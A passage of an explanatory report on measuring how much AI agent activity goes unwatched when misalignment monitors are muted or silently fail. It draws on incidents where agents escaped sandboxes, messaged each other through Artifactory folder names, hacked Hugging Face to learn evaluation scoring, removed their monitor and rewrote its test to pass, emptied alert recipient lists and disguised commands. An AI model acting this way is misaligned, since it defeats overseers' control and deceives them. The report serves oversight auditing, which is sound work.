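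The timing of the tests also matters. Sixty tests in one afternoon show how the monitor performs that day. Running one test a day for two months gives the same limit only if the failure rate stays constant, but it also finds breakdowns. If a monitor stops for good, a daily test that it reliably passes when working will fail within a day, while a monthly test will take 15 days on average to detect the failure.

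The limit applies only to cases like the ones the developer planted. If all 60 involve an agent copying passwords to a public website, the result is little evidence of how well the monitors would catch an agent that slowly widens its own permissions. OpenAI's replay of the July incident was a seeded test with realistic material, but by the same calculation, one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Its engineers also knew about the incident when they expanded the monitors. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but the company's account of the system gives no detection rates.

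In the same tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to instructions it had tuned for Sol. A developer that swaps the model inside a monitor could therefore lose detections without any visible fault, and should reset its count of successes to zero after the swap.

A monitor may also react differently to artificial cases than to real ones. OpenAI says that newer models under evaluation are better at detecting synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed as a test, and a model that reviews transcripts might detect the same clues. It is hard to guess which way this would skew the results. In one OpenAI study, some models complied with warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which the company found somewhat surprising. Recorded incidents with the names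 and details changed are probably the best test material, although a developer with few incidents will soon run out.

### Tests that look like real alarms

Seeded tests take up responders' time. If a developer tests 200 monitors once a week and each alarm takes a person 10 minutes, responders spend about 33 hours a week on tests. Most of the tests can end at a program that receives the alarm just before it would page someone. If the 200 monitors share 20 routes to responders, one full test per route per week takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes of responders' time.

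Some material for testing monitors may already exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet and escape their security boundaries. These attempts are meant to test containment, but a developer could also check whether each one set off the alarm it should have.

Frequent tests can teach people to ignore alarms. If a team receives one real critical alarm a month and one test a week, about four in five of its critical alarms are tests, and someone woken at 3 a.m. may assume the alarm is another test. Labeling the alarm "TEST" avoids confusion, but the result then shows only that the message arrived, not whether the responder would have understood the evidence or known how to stop the job.

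A compromise is to label most tests openly and hide the label on a few. Before sending a planted case as a hidden test, the developer records its identifier in a separate system. The responder sees an ordinary alarm and writes down a first decision, and the software then reveals that it was a test. Someone on duty must be able to look up the identifier at once in case the responder is about to shut down something important. If critical alerts pause work automatically, the planted case should run in a job that nobody needs, so the developer can test the pause too.

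The label must stay out of everything the monitor reads. Otherwise the test may measure whether the monitor recognizes the label, and an agent that learned about the label could mark its own misconduct as a drill. An existing rule that mutes jobs labelled "test" would also suppress the planted alarm.

Agents should not be able to edit the tests either. In the second case OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent moving some software removed its misalignment monitor. According to Help Net Security, the agent also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. With the monitor gone, the new test would have passed every time.

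Alarms triggered by planted tests need to be excluded from the fleet's other statistics. Otherwise, a monitor that receives one test a day will never appear silent for six days, even if it has stopped receiving real traffic, and the tests will inflate its firing rate. The program that sends the tests can also fail silently, so a report of "no failed tests" is reassuring only if it gives the number of tests due and the number sent.

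## Calculating how much coverage is muted

The shelving log, the comparison with the register and the tests for silent failure give a developer a list of the periods when each monitor was muted. To calculate the share of AI activity that went unwatched, the developer has to combine this list with a record of which monitors cover which activity. If two monitors read the same transcripts, muting one leaves the other working, but muting the only monitor on a group of jobs leaves those jobs unwatched.

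### Dividing activity into cells

The record is a grid with a row for each type of activity, such as coding or training runs, and a column for each type of misbehaviour, such as leaving a sandbox or deceiving a user. In each cell, the developer lists the monitors that could detect that misbehaviour in that activity and get an alarm to a person.

The columns are necessary because a monitor can read every transcript and still miss some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. After unwanted behaviour, the company paused internal access, then added a monitor that follows the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor that checks one action at a time would belong in the column for forbidden commands, but not in a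 column for misconduct spread over several days.

A seeded test can show whether a monitor belongs in a cell. If a monitor never flags planted cases of deception in coding transcripts, the developer should not list it in that cell. The same test shows where raising a threshold has muted a monitor. A monitor whose threshold went from 80 to 99 counts as muted in every cell where it no longer catches the planted cases it caught at 80. If an exclusion covers only one job type, that job type needs its own row.

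OpenAI may soon have much of the material for such a grid. According to Help Net Security, the company intends to demand a monitoring safety case for each category of workload and to shut down automatically any workload that falls short. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The grid would have a row for each workload category, and evidence from the safety cases would help fill the cells.

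Each row also needs a weight, which is its share of all activity. For one type of misbehaviour, the calculation is then:

never assigned = total weight of the cells that have no monitor

muted share = sum over all other cells of (weight × fraction of the cell's activity that took place while all its monitors were muted)

coverage = 100% − never assigned − muted share

Activity with no assigned monitor is as unwatched as activity whose monitors are muted, but the two are counted separately because they need different repairs. Building or extending a monitor may take months, while restoring a muted one may take a minute. OpenAI's unmonitored July evaluation, for example, counts as never assigned. When an agent launches a deployment with monitoring switched off, that deployment counts as muted if the register requires a monitor on that kind of job.

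### A worked example

A developer has three monitors that can detect agents leaving their sandboxes. Over a month, monitor A was muted 10% of the time, B 20% and C 25%. The table is based on the assumption that the monitors were muted independently of one another, so the chance that any given two were muted at once is the product of their percentages.

| Activity | Weight | Monitors | Time when all were muted | Unwatched activity |
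|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 50% | A and B | 10% × 20% = 2% | 1.0% |
| Training runs | 30% | A and C | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Evaluations | 15% | C | 25% | 3.75% |
| Research tools | 5% | None | No monitor to mute | 5.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **10.5%** |

The muted share is 5.5% of activity, another 5% never had a monitor, and the remaining 89.5% is covered. Evaluations make up 15% of activity but account for about two-thirds of the muted share, because no other monitor backs up monitor C there.

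The total depends on how much the mutes overlapped. If B and C were working whenever A was muted, coding and training were never unwatched, so only evaluations and research tools contribute, and the total falls to 3.75% + 5% = 8.75%. If B and C were both muted whenever A was, coding and training were each unwatched 10% of the time. They add 5% and 3%, which raises the total to 16.75%. A developer that knows only how long each monitor was muted cannot narrow this range.

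The same monitors and mutes can give a very different result for another type of misbehaviour. If A cannot recognise deception, coding depends on B alone and training on C alone. The muted share for deception is then 50% × 20% + 30% × 25% + 15% × 25% = 21.25%, nearly four times the figure for leaving a sandbox. The average of the two is about 13%, which is accurate for neither, so the developer should publish a separate figure for each type of misbehaviour.

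### Why mutes coincide

Assuming that monitors are independent is usually too optimistic. A noisy experiment can set off A and B together, and an engineer may silence both with one rule. Two monitors may read from the same transcript feed, use the same credential or send their alarms through the same paging service. A rule that limits pages to working hours holds back every monitor's pages at the same time. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure.

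In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher said that the company checked each agent's run several times with different monitors, including some based on older models. Using different models makes it less likely that every monitor misjudges the same transcript. It doesn't help if the transcripts stop arriving, because then none of the monitors will raise an alarm.

Even a small shared cause of muting increases unwatched time. If all three monitors in the worked example use a paging service that was down 2% of the time, coding is unwatched 3.5% of the time instead of 2%, training is unwatched 3.9% of the time instead of 2.5%, and the muted share rises from 5.5% to 6.6%. This assumes that each monitor's total muted time stays the same and that the rest of its mutes remain independent. Adding monitors to coding cannot reduce its unwatched time below 2% while they all rely on that service.

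When an alarm must pass through successive stages of one monitoring system, muting any stage blocks it. If three stages are each muted 5% of the time, independently, the alarm is blocked 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). When separate monitors work side by side, each with its own route to a person, an alarm can still get through if any one of them is unmuted. Three such monitors, each muted independently 5% of the time, would all be muted only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³).

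OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it uses multiple layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. This fairly describes sandboxing and monitoring together, since a sandbox still restricts an agent when the monitor is off. The stages within the monitoring system don't back each other up in this way, so the muted time for each monitor in the example must include every break in the route from the transcript to the person.

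A random sample like OpenAI's 5% covers only a little of the activity that muted probes miss. If probes screened 20% of a developer's activity and were muted a tenth of the time, the sample would reduce the muted share of all activity only from 2.0% to 1.9%.

A developer can also stop mutes from coinciding. When an engineer asks to mute A, the software can check the grid and refuse if B or C is already muted. In the worked example, this would reduce the muted share from 5.5% to 3.75% without reducing how long each monitor is muted. Only a second monitor on evaluations, or less muting of C, could reduce it further.

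### Measuring the overlap

An analyst with good records does not need to assume independence. The analyst first merges each monitor's muted periods, whatever their cause, so that time when it was both shelved and broken counts once, and then finds the periods when every monitor in a cell was muted. In a 720-hour month, the example might look like this.

| Activity | Hours expected if independent | Hours in the records | Contribution to the muted share |
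|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 14.4 | 40 | 2.78% |
| Training runs | 18 | 30 | 1.25% |
| Evaluations | 180 | 180 | 3.75% |
| **Total** | | | **7.78%** |

A and B were muted together for almost three times as long as would be expected if they were muted independently. An auditor should look for the reason, which may be a single rule or a shared component that nobody had noted.

Hours still only approximate activity. Engineers tend to mute monitors while they are at work, which may also be when coding agents are busiest. If the 40 hours contained 8% of the month's coding transcripts, coding would contribute 4 percentage points to the muted share instead of 2.78, bringing the total to 9%. The analyst should therefore count the transcripts produced during each overlap, using the same independent source as the item counts.

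The exact start of a silent failure is often unknown. If a weekly seeded test of C passed on the 8th and failed on the 15th, C might have been broken for a few minutes or for seven days. Seven days is 23% of a 30-day month, so for evaluations alone the uncertainty is up to 3.5 percentage points. The developer can calculate the muted share once from the last successful test and again from the first failed one, and publish both results.

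Some monitors read stored transcripts after a mute ends. Their alarms are still useful but may come too late to stop the misbehaviour. It makes sense to set a deadline for each type of misbehaviour, perhaps 30 minutes for an escape and a week for a pattern of small deceptions. Activity counts as muted if no alarm about it could have reached a person before the deadline. The developer can separately report how much of that activity the monitors eventually read.

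### What the average monitor shows

The three monitors were muted for 10%, 20% and 25% of the time, or 18.3% on average. This average shows how much of the time a typical monitor was muted, as the shelved share does for shelving alone, and it is useful for deciding how much maintenance the fleet needs. It doesn't measure how much coverage was muted, because it doesn't account for what each monitor covers or whether another was on duty.

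The difference matters when a developer chooses what to repair. The table shows the effect of four changes to the worked example, assuming the mutes are independent.

| Change | Average muted time | Muted share | Never assigned | Total unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| B is never muted | 11.7% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| C is muted 5% of the time instead of 25% | 11.7% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
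| A also covers evaluations | 18.3% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| A also covers research tools | 18.3% | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

Reducing the muted time of either B or C by 20 percentage points lowers the average muted time equally. But the reduction for C cuts unwatched activity by 3.6 points, while the reduction for B cuts it by only 1 point, because A already covers everything that B covers.

Extending A to research tools is the best of the four changes, but it raises the muted share. Five percent of activity gains a monitor that is muted a tenth of the time, which adds 0.5 points to the muted share and removes all 5 points that had no monitor. A manager judged only on the muted share would have a reason to avoid this change. The manager could also lower the muted share by deleting a permanently muted monitor from the register, because the activity it covered would then count as never having had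 a monitor. The total unwatched share would stay the same, so the developer should always publish that total along with its two parts, the muted share and the share with no monitor.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to weight coverage is by volume, but the result depends on the unit. Suppose agents have 1,000 short conversations with 5 actions each and carry out 10 long runs with 2,000 actions each. If the only monitor on long runs is muted, the muted share is about 1% of sessions but 80% of actions. Actions are probably the better unit for agents, since each one is an opportunity to do damage. For misconduct that only shows over a whole run, the developer could count runs but list the long ones separately.

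Measuring by volume also counts every action equally. An agent with administrator rights can do far more damage than one that can only edit a copy of some code, and an evaluation of hacking skills gives a model the tools and a reason to attack something. A developer can adjust for these differences by multiplying each row's volume by a risk score and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

The following table applies two invented sets of scores to the worked example. In the privilege version, research tools have administrator rights and count ten times. In the harm version, training runs count twice and evaluations four times.

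| Weighted by | Muted share | Never assigned | Total unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Privilege | 3.8% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Possible harm | 10.0% | 2.9% | 12.9% |

All three rows describe the same month, but the most urgent problem depends on whether coverage is weighted by privilege or by possible harm. It is the unmonitored research tools in the first case and the muting of monitor C in the second.

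Nobody can measure the scores precisely, and a developer could choose them to make its fleet look good. The developer should therefore set them before it sees the results, keep them fixed for at least a year, and publish the volume figures too. Weighting works badly for the most extreme harms. If one cell could involve a catastrophe, a score large enough to reflect that would make every other cell almost irrelevant to the total, while a modest score would let good coverage elsewhere hide that cell's failure. A separate rule is better. For example, the rule could require that the cell never go more than ten minutes without a working monitor.

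Weights based on volume also change as people use AI differently. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI cautions that what it learns from monitoring depends on the workloads that models encounter, and that changing users and tasks make models harder to compare. The muted share depends on workloads in the same way. If evaluations in the worked example grew to 30% of activity and coding fell to 35%, the muted share would rise from 5.5% to about 9%, even though no monitor was muted for longer. Recalculating the new month with the old weights would give 5.5% again, showing that the whole increase came from the change in activity. Agents would still have done more unwatched work, so the developer needs both numbers.

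### Published coverage figures

OpenAI has published several coverage figures, each a share of a different body of activity. In March 2026, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. METR and Redwood Research estimated that, as of July, 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The Tribune lists OpenAI's wider claims from October, and *Managing frontier AI risk* lists those from November.

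| Date in 2026 | Activity in the denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding-agent traffic | Over 99.9% monitored |
| July | Internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 | 75% to 94% eligible |
| October | Reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | All monitored |
| October | Internal Codex traffic | All monitored |
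| October | Workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most monitored |
| November | Internal deployments of frontier models that use tools | All monitored |
| November | Internal and external deployment settings of frontier models | Most monitored |

The rows can't be read as a trend because they cover different kinds of work and different models. The July estimate is not limited to coding, so coverage did not necessarily fall after March. The strongest October claims concern only the most capable models and Codex, which doesn't establish that total coverage reached 100%. OpenAI did extend monitoring to kinds of work that had none, but these figures don't show how many percentage points total coverage rose.

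"Most" is especially hard to interpret when it refers to workloads or settings. A developer that monitors nine settings out of ten covers most of them, but the tenth could carry half of the traffic. For use outside the company, coverage also depends on the type of connection. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors outside requests with tools that arrive through its Responses API, one of the interfaces that customers' programs use to reach its models, but not requests through another interface, Chat Completions. The monitor may also have less context for customers who have an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data.

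"Monitored" traffic can also be checked at different depths. Some gets only a quick screening by activation probes. For internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, the reviewer model runs at the end of every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart for this traffic. Coverage, as defined here, includes both probes and reviewers if their findings can reach a person, so a developer should say how much of its coverage comes from each.

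Comparable percentages for other developers would show whether OpenAI's coverage is unusual. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about how they monitored AI inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the report's executive summary gives no coverage percentage for any of them. METR let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If METR asked each company to fill in the same grid, it could publish the range of muted shares without naming any company.

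### What the figures leave out

None of OpenAI's coverage figures shows how much of the coverage is muted. The figures describe which activity has monitors assigned to it, or at most which activity the monitors read, and muting a monitor can leave both unchanged. For example, when an agent at OpenAI emptied a monitor's recipient lists, the activity would still have counted as monitored.

Even brief muting could affect more traffic than the gaps OpenAI has reported. By March, the monitor behind the 99.9% figure had been running for about five months, and 0.1% of that time is less than four hours. If all alerts from coding agents had gone undelivered for one day during those five months, about 0.7% of the traffic would have been muted, roughly seven times the stated gap. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the 99.9% figure does not rule it out.

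The closest published figure to a muted share comes from the compaction events that OpenAI's system did not review. METR estimates that 0.8% of internal Codex traffic had no monitor assigned and that a silent failure muted up to about 9.9%. The muted share could therefore have been about 12 times as large as the 0.8% that the eligibility figure reveals. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover exactly the same period.

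OpenAI's limits on paging make an even larger difference. If its working hours total 40 a week, the working-hours rule leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours (76%) without pages. If activity were constant and an alarm had to reach someone within 30 minutes, about three-quarters of the activity under that rule would be muted, except where an automatic pause took over. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, so by the same standard, all of it would be muted unless someone was watching the alerts anyway. If the deadline were one week and someone read the log every Monday, the muted share could be zero.

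## Estimating what the muted alarms would have caught

The muted share measures exposure, not harm, because agents may have done nothing wrong while their monitors were muted. To assess the harm, a developer has to estimate how many real incidents went unreported.

A quick estimate applies the incident rate from monitored activity to muted activity. If working monitors found 46 incidents in 920,000 transcripts, or one in 20,000, then 80,000 muted transcripts would contain about 4. But muted activity is often unusual, because engineers mute monitors on noisy experiments and may lower a model's other safeguards for the same work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in a hacking evaluation could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A rate from ordinary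 use could therefore be 100 times too low for an evaluation, and the 4 incidents could be 400, so it is better to examine the muted activity itself.

### Sampling suppressed alerts

Some monitors keep recording while muted, as one did after an OpenAI agent emptied the monitor's recipient lists. When they do, reviewers can draw a random sample of the suppressed alerts and investigate each one as if it had just arrived, reading the whole transcript, not just the monitor's summary.

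Suppose the log contains 10,000 suppressed alerts, and reviewers examine 300 at random without finding a real incident. If 100 of the alerts had been real, each would have had a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance of missing all 100 would have been 0.97^100, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 100 of the suppressed alerts, or 1%, were real incidents.

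| Real incidents found in 300 alerts | Best estimate for all 10,000 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1%, or about 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 1.6%, or about 158 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.6%, or about 258 |

A clean sample is good evidence that real incidents were uncommon, but not that there were none. Reviewers would have to examine about 2,600 alerts without finding a real incident to lower the limit from 100 incidents to 10, and 9,500 to rule out even one with 95% confidence.

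The table treats each real alert as a separate incident, but an incident that sets off many alerts is much easier to find. For example, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had set off one of the 10,000 alerts, a sample of 300 would contain about 21 alerts from the attack. If a lone agent set off one alert by copying a password, that alert would have a 3% chance of appearing in the sample.

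### Sampling the most dangerous activity more heavily

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 alerts concern agents with administrator rights. A random sample of 300 would include about 6 of these. If none of the 6 is a real incident, there could still be up to 77 real incidents among the 200, at 95% confidence.

Reviewers could instead examine all 200, plus a random 100 of the other 9,800. Barring their own mistakes, they would then know how many incidents the dangerous group contained. But they would know less about the rest, which could still contain about 290 incidents even if reviewers found none in the 100 alerts they sampled.

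Each incident they find must count for the number of alerts it represents, which is 1 in the group they examined fully and 98 in the other. If they find 6 incidents, all involving administrator rights, the best estimate for the whole log is 6. Dividing 6 by 300 and multiplying by 10,000 would wrongly give 200, because it assumes every alert was equally likely to be selected.

### Reviewers' mistakes

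These limits assume that reviewers recognise every real incident they read. If they recognise only 75%, the limit of 100 rises to about 133. A developer can measure the recognition rate by adding known incidents to the sample without telling reviewers, as it does with seeded tests of the monitors.

False positives can distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless alerts to be real, they will report about 3 incidents in a sample of 300 that contains none, and the estimate for the log will be 100 incidents. A second person should confirm every incident before it is counted.

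People may be worse at this work than a developer expects. In Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, human reviewers spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript, looking for sabotage hidden in ordinary tasks. They scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means they would rate a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one about 65% of the time. The best AI monitor in the study, the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87. Reviewers of suppressed alerts have an advantage, since the monitor has already flagged something suspicious. But at 103 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 515 hours, or about 13 weeks of one person's time.

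### Rerunning a monitor that was off

If the monitor recorded nothing, the developer can run it over stored transcripts. The developer has to give the monitor each part of a transcript in order, with only the information available at that moment, and then add the usual delay before an alert reaches a person. Otherwise the replay will show that the monitor can recognise a finished incident, but not whether the warning would have come in time.

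The estimate also depends on which version of the monitor is run on the stored transcripts. Suppose the muted version finds 8 real incidents, and the current version finds those 8 and 6 more. Muting made the developer miss 8 incidents. The muted version would have missed the other 6 anyway, but they still need investigating.

A replay can cover every transcript, so it is better than sampling for finding very rare incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own past cybersecurity evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic had mistakenly left internet access open in 141,006 runs, and that its models hacked into real companies in three of them. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three, and Anthropic would have needed to sample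 about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance.

### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

The best-known replay concerns activity that no misalignment monitor covered, but the method is the same for a muted monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, from July 8, the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and how they left messages for one another in its folder names.

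For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their answers. They compromised its systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

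OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the recorded behaviour. In August, it said these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In October, after expanding the system, it said the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

The length of the warning depends on which event counts as the first escape. Agents reached the internet on July 8, at least two days before the breach. On the night of July 9, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox separately bypassed the network controls, which better fits "more than 30 hours". The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it believes responders could have interrupted the activity well before the models reached external services. This is plausible for Hugging Face but less certain for Modal, a cloud platform where OpenAI says an agent found a customer's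 application on July 9 and then took it over.

The result is encouraging, but during its investigation OpenAI had used hindsight to improve a monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. If those improvements carried over to the replayed system, the test is evidence that OpenAI can now recognise this attack, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise a new one. Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. METR and Redwood Research tested the system only as it stood on or before July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they did not verify the later fixes.

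Replaying one incident also can't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce. A monitor that flagged every agent would have caught this attack within 30 minutes too, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and responders could not have investigated them all. A fairer test would include ordinary evaluations from the same week and incidents the monitor's engineers had never seen.

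The live breach in September came closer to that, because the model escaped by a different route, through DNS queries, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. The alert that quickly followed is better evidence than the replay, but it is still only one success, and OpenAI cannot count live incidents that nothing detected.

Even a timely alert may not lead anyone to act. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can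 show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An estimate of prevented harm should therefore multiply the number of timely alerts by the chance that responders would have stopped the activity.

### OpenAI's random 5% check

OpenAI's random 5% check sends the reviewer model some of the activity that the probes did not flag, to look for cases that a working monitor misses.

If the probes passed 100,000 items and the reviewer found 2 real cases in the 5,000 it received, the best estimate would be 40 missed cases in total. If it found none, there could still be about 58, since the chance that a 5% sample misses all 58 is 0.95^58, or about 5%. With the same 5% sampling rate, that limit would also be 58 for 10 million items, although 58 cases would be a much smaller share of them.

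The limit covers only cases that the reviewer recognises. To measure its misses, people or a different model would have to examine a further sample of what the reviewer passed.

According to NDTV Profit, internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning on the most advanced models skip the probes, so the 5% check provides no evidence about either. The reviewer examines this traffic without a probe flagging it first, so the reviewer's own misses matter most here.

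### Missing records and unrecognised misbehaviour

Sampling and replay both depend on complete records. If 500 of the 10,000 suppressed alerts are missing their transcripts, a sample of the other 9,500 can't limit how many of the missing 500 were real. The developer should report those 500 separately, because they may not be typical. Cleaning up after an incident can also remove records. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it cleared the agents' first message board from the service, but it had preserved the old storage beforehand. Any developer should do the same before a cleanup.

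Agents can also falsify records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of them, always on a small scale. They acknowledge that their data was missing a small fraction of the activity, and that they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. A replay is more trustworthy if the developer compares the transcripts with records that agents cannot edit, such as network logs on a separate system.

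Privacy rules limit what reviewers may read. If OpenAI has agreed to keep none of a customer's data, there may be nothing to replay. Random review also exposes a lot of harmless work to reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding showed people only the interactions that appeared problematic, partly to limit how much they read. This protects employees' privacy, but people who see only flagged cases can't estimate how many problems the monitor missed. One compromise is to run the monitor before the data are deleted and keep only its verdicts, although nobody could later check whether those verdicts were right.

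Neither method finds misbehaviour that a working monitor would miss, because there would be no suppressed alert to sample and a replay with the same monitor would miss it again. This problem may be growing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if future models become harder to monitor to the same degree as GPT-6 Astra, the company would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour.

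A second source of evidence can give a rough estimate of what the monitor misses. In January 2026, OpenAI described using models to find misbehaviour from how users react, even when the users do not realise that anything is wrong. Suppose the monitor finds 40 incidents and user reactions reveal 30, 12 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught 40% of the incidents revealed by user reactions, so its 40 incidents are probably about 40% of a total of 100. Together the two methods found 58, leaving about 42 that both missed.

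This calculation assumes that the two methods detect cases independently. If both tend to detect the same obvious cases, the true total is higher than the estimate. Many training runs and evaluations have no users to react, so the second source has to be something else, such as security logs. OpenAI discovered the July attack when its cybersecurity monitoring detected unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials.

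## Reviewing the fleet at regular intervals

Auditing a fleet for muted monitors changes nothing unless somebody decides which ones to turn back on. Someone also has to repeat both steps, because new mutes keep appearing. US law has required pipeline companies to do something similar since 2012.

### The pipeline rules

A pipeline controller may watch hundreds of miles of pipe through a computer system called SCADA, which gathers pressures, flow rates and valve positions. The National Transportation Safety Board studied accidents in which controllers had been slow to respond to the first signs of a leak, and recommended that companies review and audit their alarms. In 2006 Congress ordered the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) to put the recommendation into effect, and PHMSA issued its rules in December 2009.

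The rule for oil and other hazardous liquids is eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 192.631 sets the same monthly duty for gas. At least once each calendar month, a company must identify the points (individual readings or statuses in SCADA) that affect safety and meet any of these conditions:

- Someone has taken the point "off scan", so SCADA no longer updates it from the field.
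- Someone has inhibited its alarms.
- It has generated false alarms.
- It has shown a forced or manually entered value for longer than the maintenance or operating work required.

Listing false alarms beside inhibited ones makes sense because people tend to inhibit alarms that keep proving false. But the list can miss silent failures. A pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading, for example, meets none of the four conditions.

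The time limit in the last condition could also be read as applying to all four. If so, a company would not have to list an alarm that it inhibited for a repair still in progress, but someone would first have to decide how long the repair should take. An AI developer can avoid the question by listing every mute and noting which ones are still in place after the reason for them has ended.

The phrase "each calendar month" also lets a company wait 61 days between reviews of its points, for example from July 1 to August 31. The same rule allows at most 15 months between yearly duties but sets no maximum interval for the monthly one.

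One of those yearly duties is to verify the settings of safety-related alarms, which companies must also do whenever they calibrate or change the instruments. This check is the most likely to find a raised threshold, but it could come 15 months after the threshold was raised. Software can compare an AI monitor's threshold with the register every night.

### Why a weekly review became a monthly one

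PHMSA had proposed both weekly and monthly reviews in 2008. The weekly review would have included events that should have set off an alarm but did not. Industry groups objected, and some companies said they would have to hire staff just for the reviews. One company estimated that the weekly review would cost $52,000 a year.

The final rule requires a single, narrower monthly review, plus a yearly review of the company's alarm management plan. PHMSA accepted that alarm conditions were unlikely to change much in a week without a significant event, and that the response to that event would usually deal with its effect on alarms.

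This argument is reasonable for a pipeline, where much of the equipment stays the same for years. It is weaker for an AI developer, which may change its models, its agents' tools and its monitors' instructions within a month. The regulator also gave up the search for missing alarms, partly because it would have required examining SCADA data in detail. An AI developer can automate much of that search by replaying stored transcripts.

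The agency also dropped a one-time check of every SCADA point, reasoning that everyday use would probably have revealed any significant fault. That is plausible for a wrong pressure reading, which a controller may notice because it conflicts with the readings around it, but a muted alarm creates no such conflict. Equifax, for example, used its network for many months without noticing that its inspection device could no longer read encrypted traffic.

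### From the list to the repair

The rule requires companies to address the deficiencies they find but sets no deadline. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) advises companies to find out why an alarm is not working and return it to service promptly. It also advises them to keep an itemized list of deficiencies with the date of discovery, the planned correction, the completion date or schedule, and the basis for both the correction and its timing. Companies are then advised to analyse the list for common causes and trends. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that follows it can probably show that it complies with the rule.

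A developer that copies this list should add the date when each mute began. Otherwise a monitor muted 200 days ago and found in yesterday's review will look like a new problem. The time from mute to discovery shows how well the reviews work, and the time from discovery to repair shows how quickly the owners respond.

PHMSA's *Enforcement Update* (2017) gives a rough idea of how much alarm management has mattered in enforcement. It describes 19 penalty items for control-room violations, which drew $2.4 million in civil penalties. Alarm management accounted for 17 of the 19. About $2.3 million of the total was for violations that made an incident more severe, and $85,000 was for violations that helped to cause one. One would expect this split if poor alarm management mainly delays the response to a leak.

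However, the rule's alarm section contains six duties, so the 17 items do not show how often companies neglected the monthly list. The items also cover only violations linked to incidents, and a company could skip its reviews for years without having an incident.

The average penalty was about $126,000 per item. If each monthly review cost $1,000, a company would save $12,000 a year by skipping them, so the penalty alone would deter skipping only if the yearly chance of paying one exceeded about 10%. The cost of a spill is a much stronger reason to do the reviews.

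### Reviewing the numbers and auditing the process

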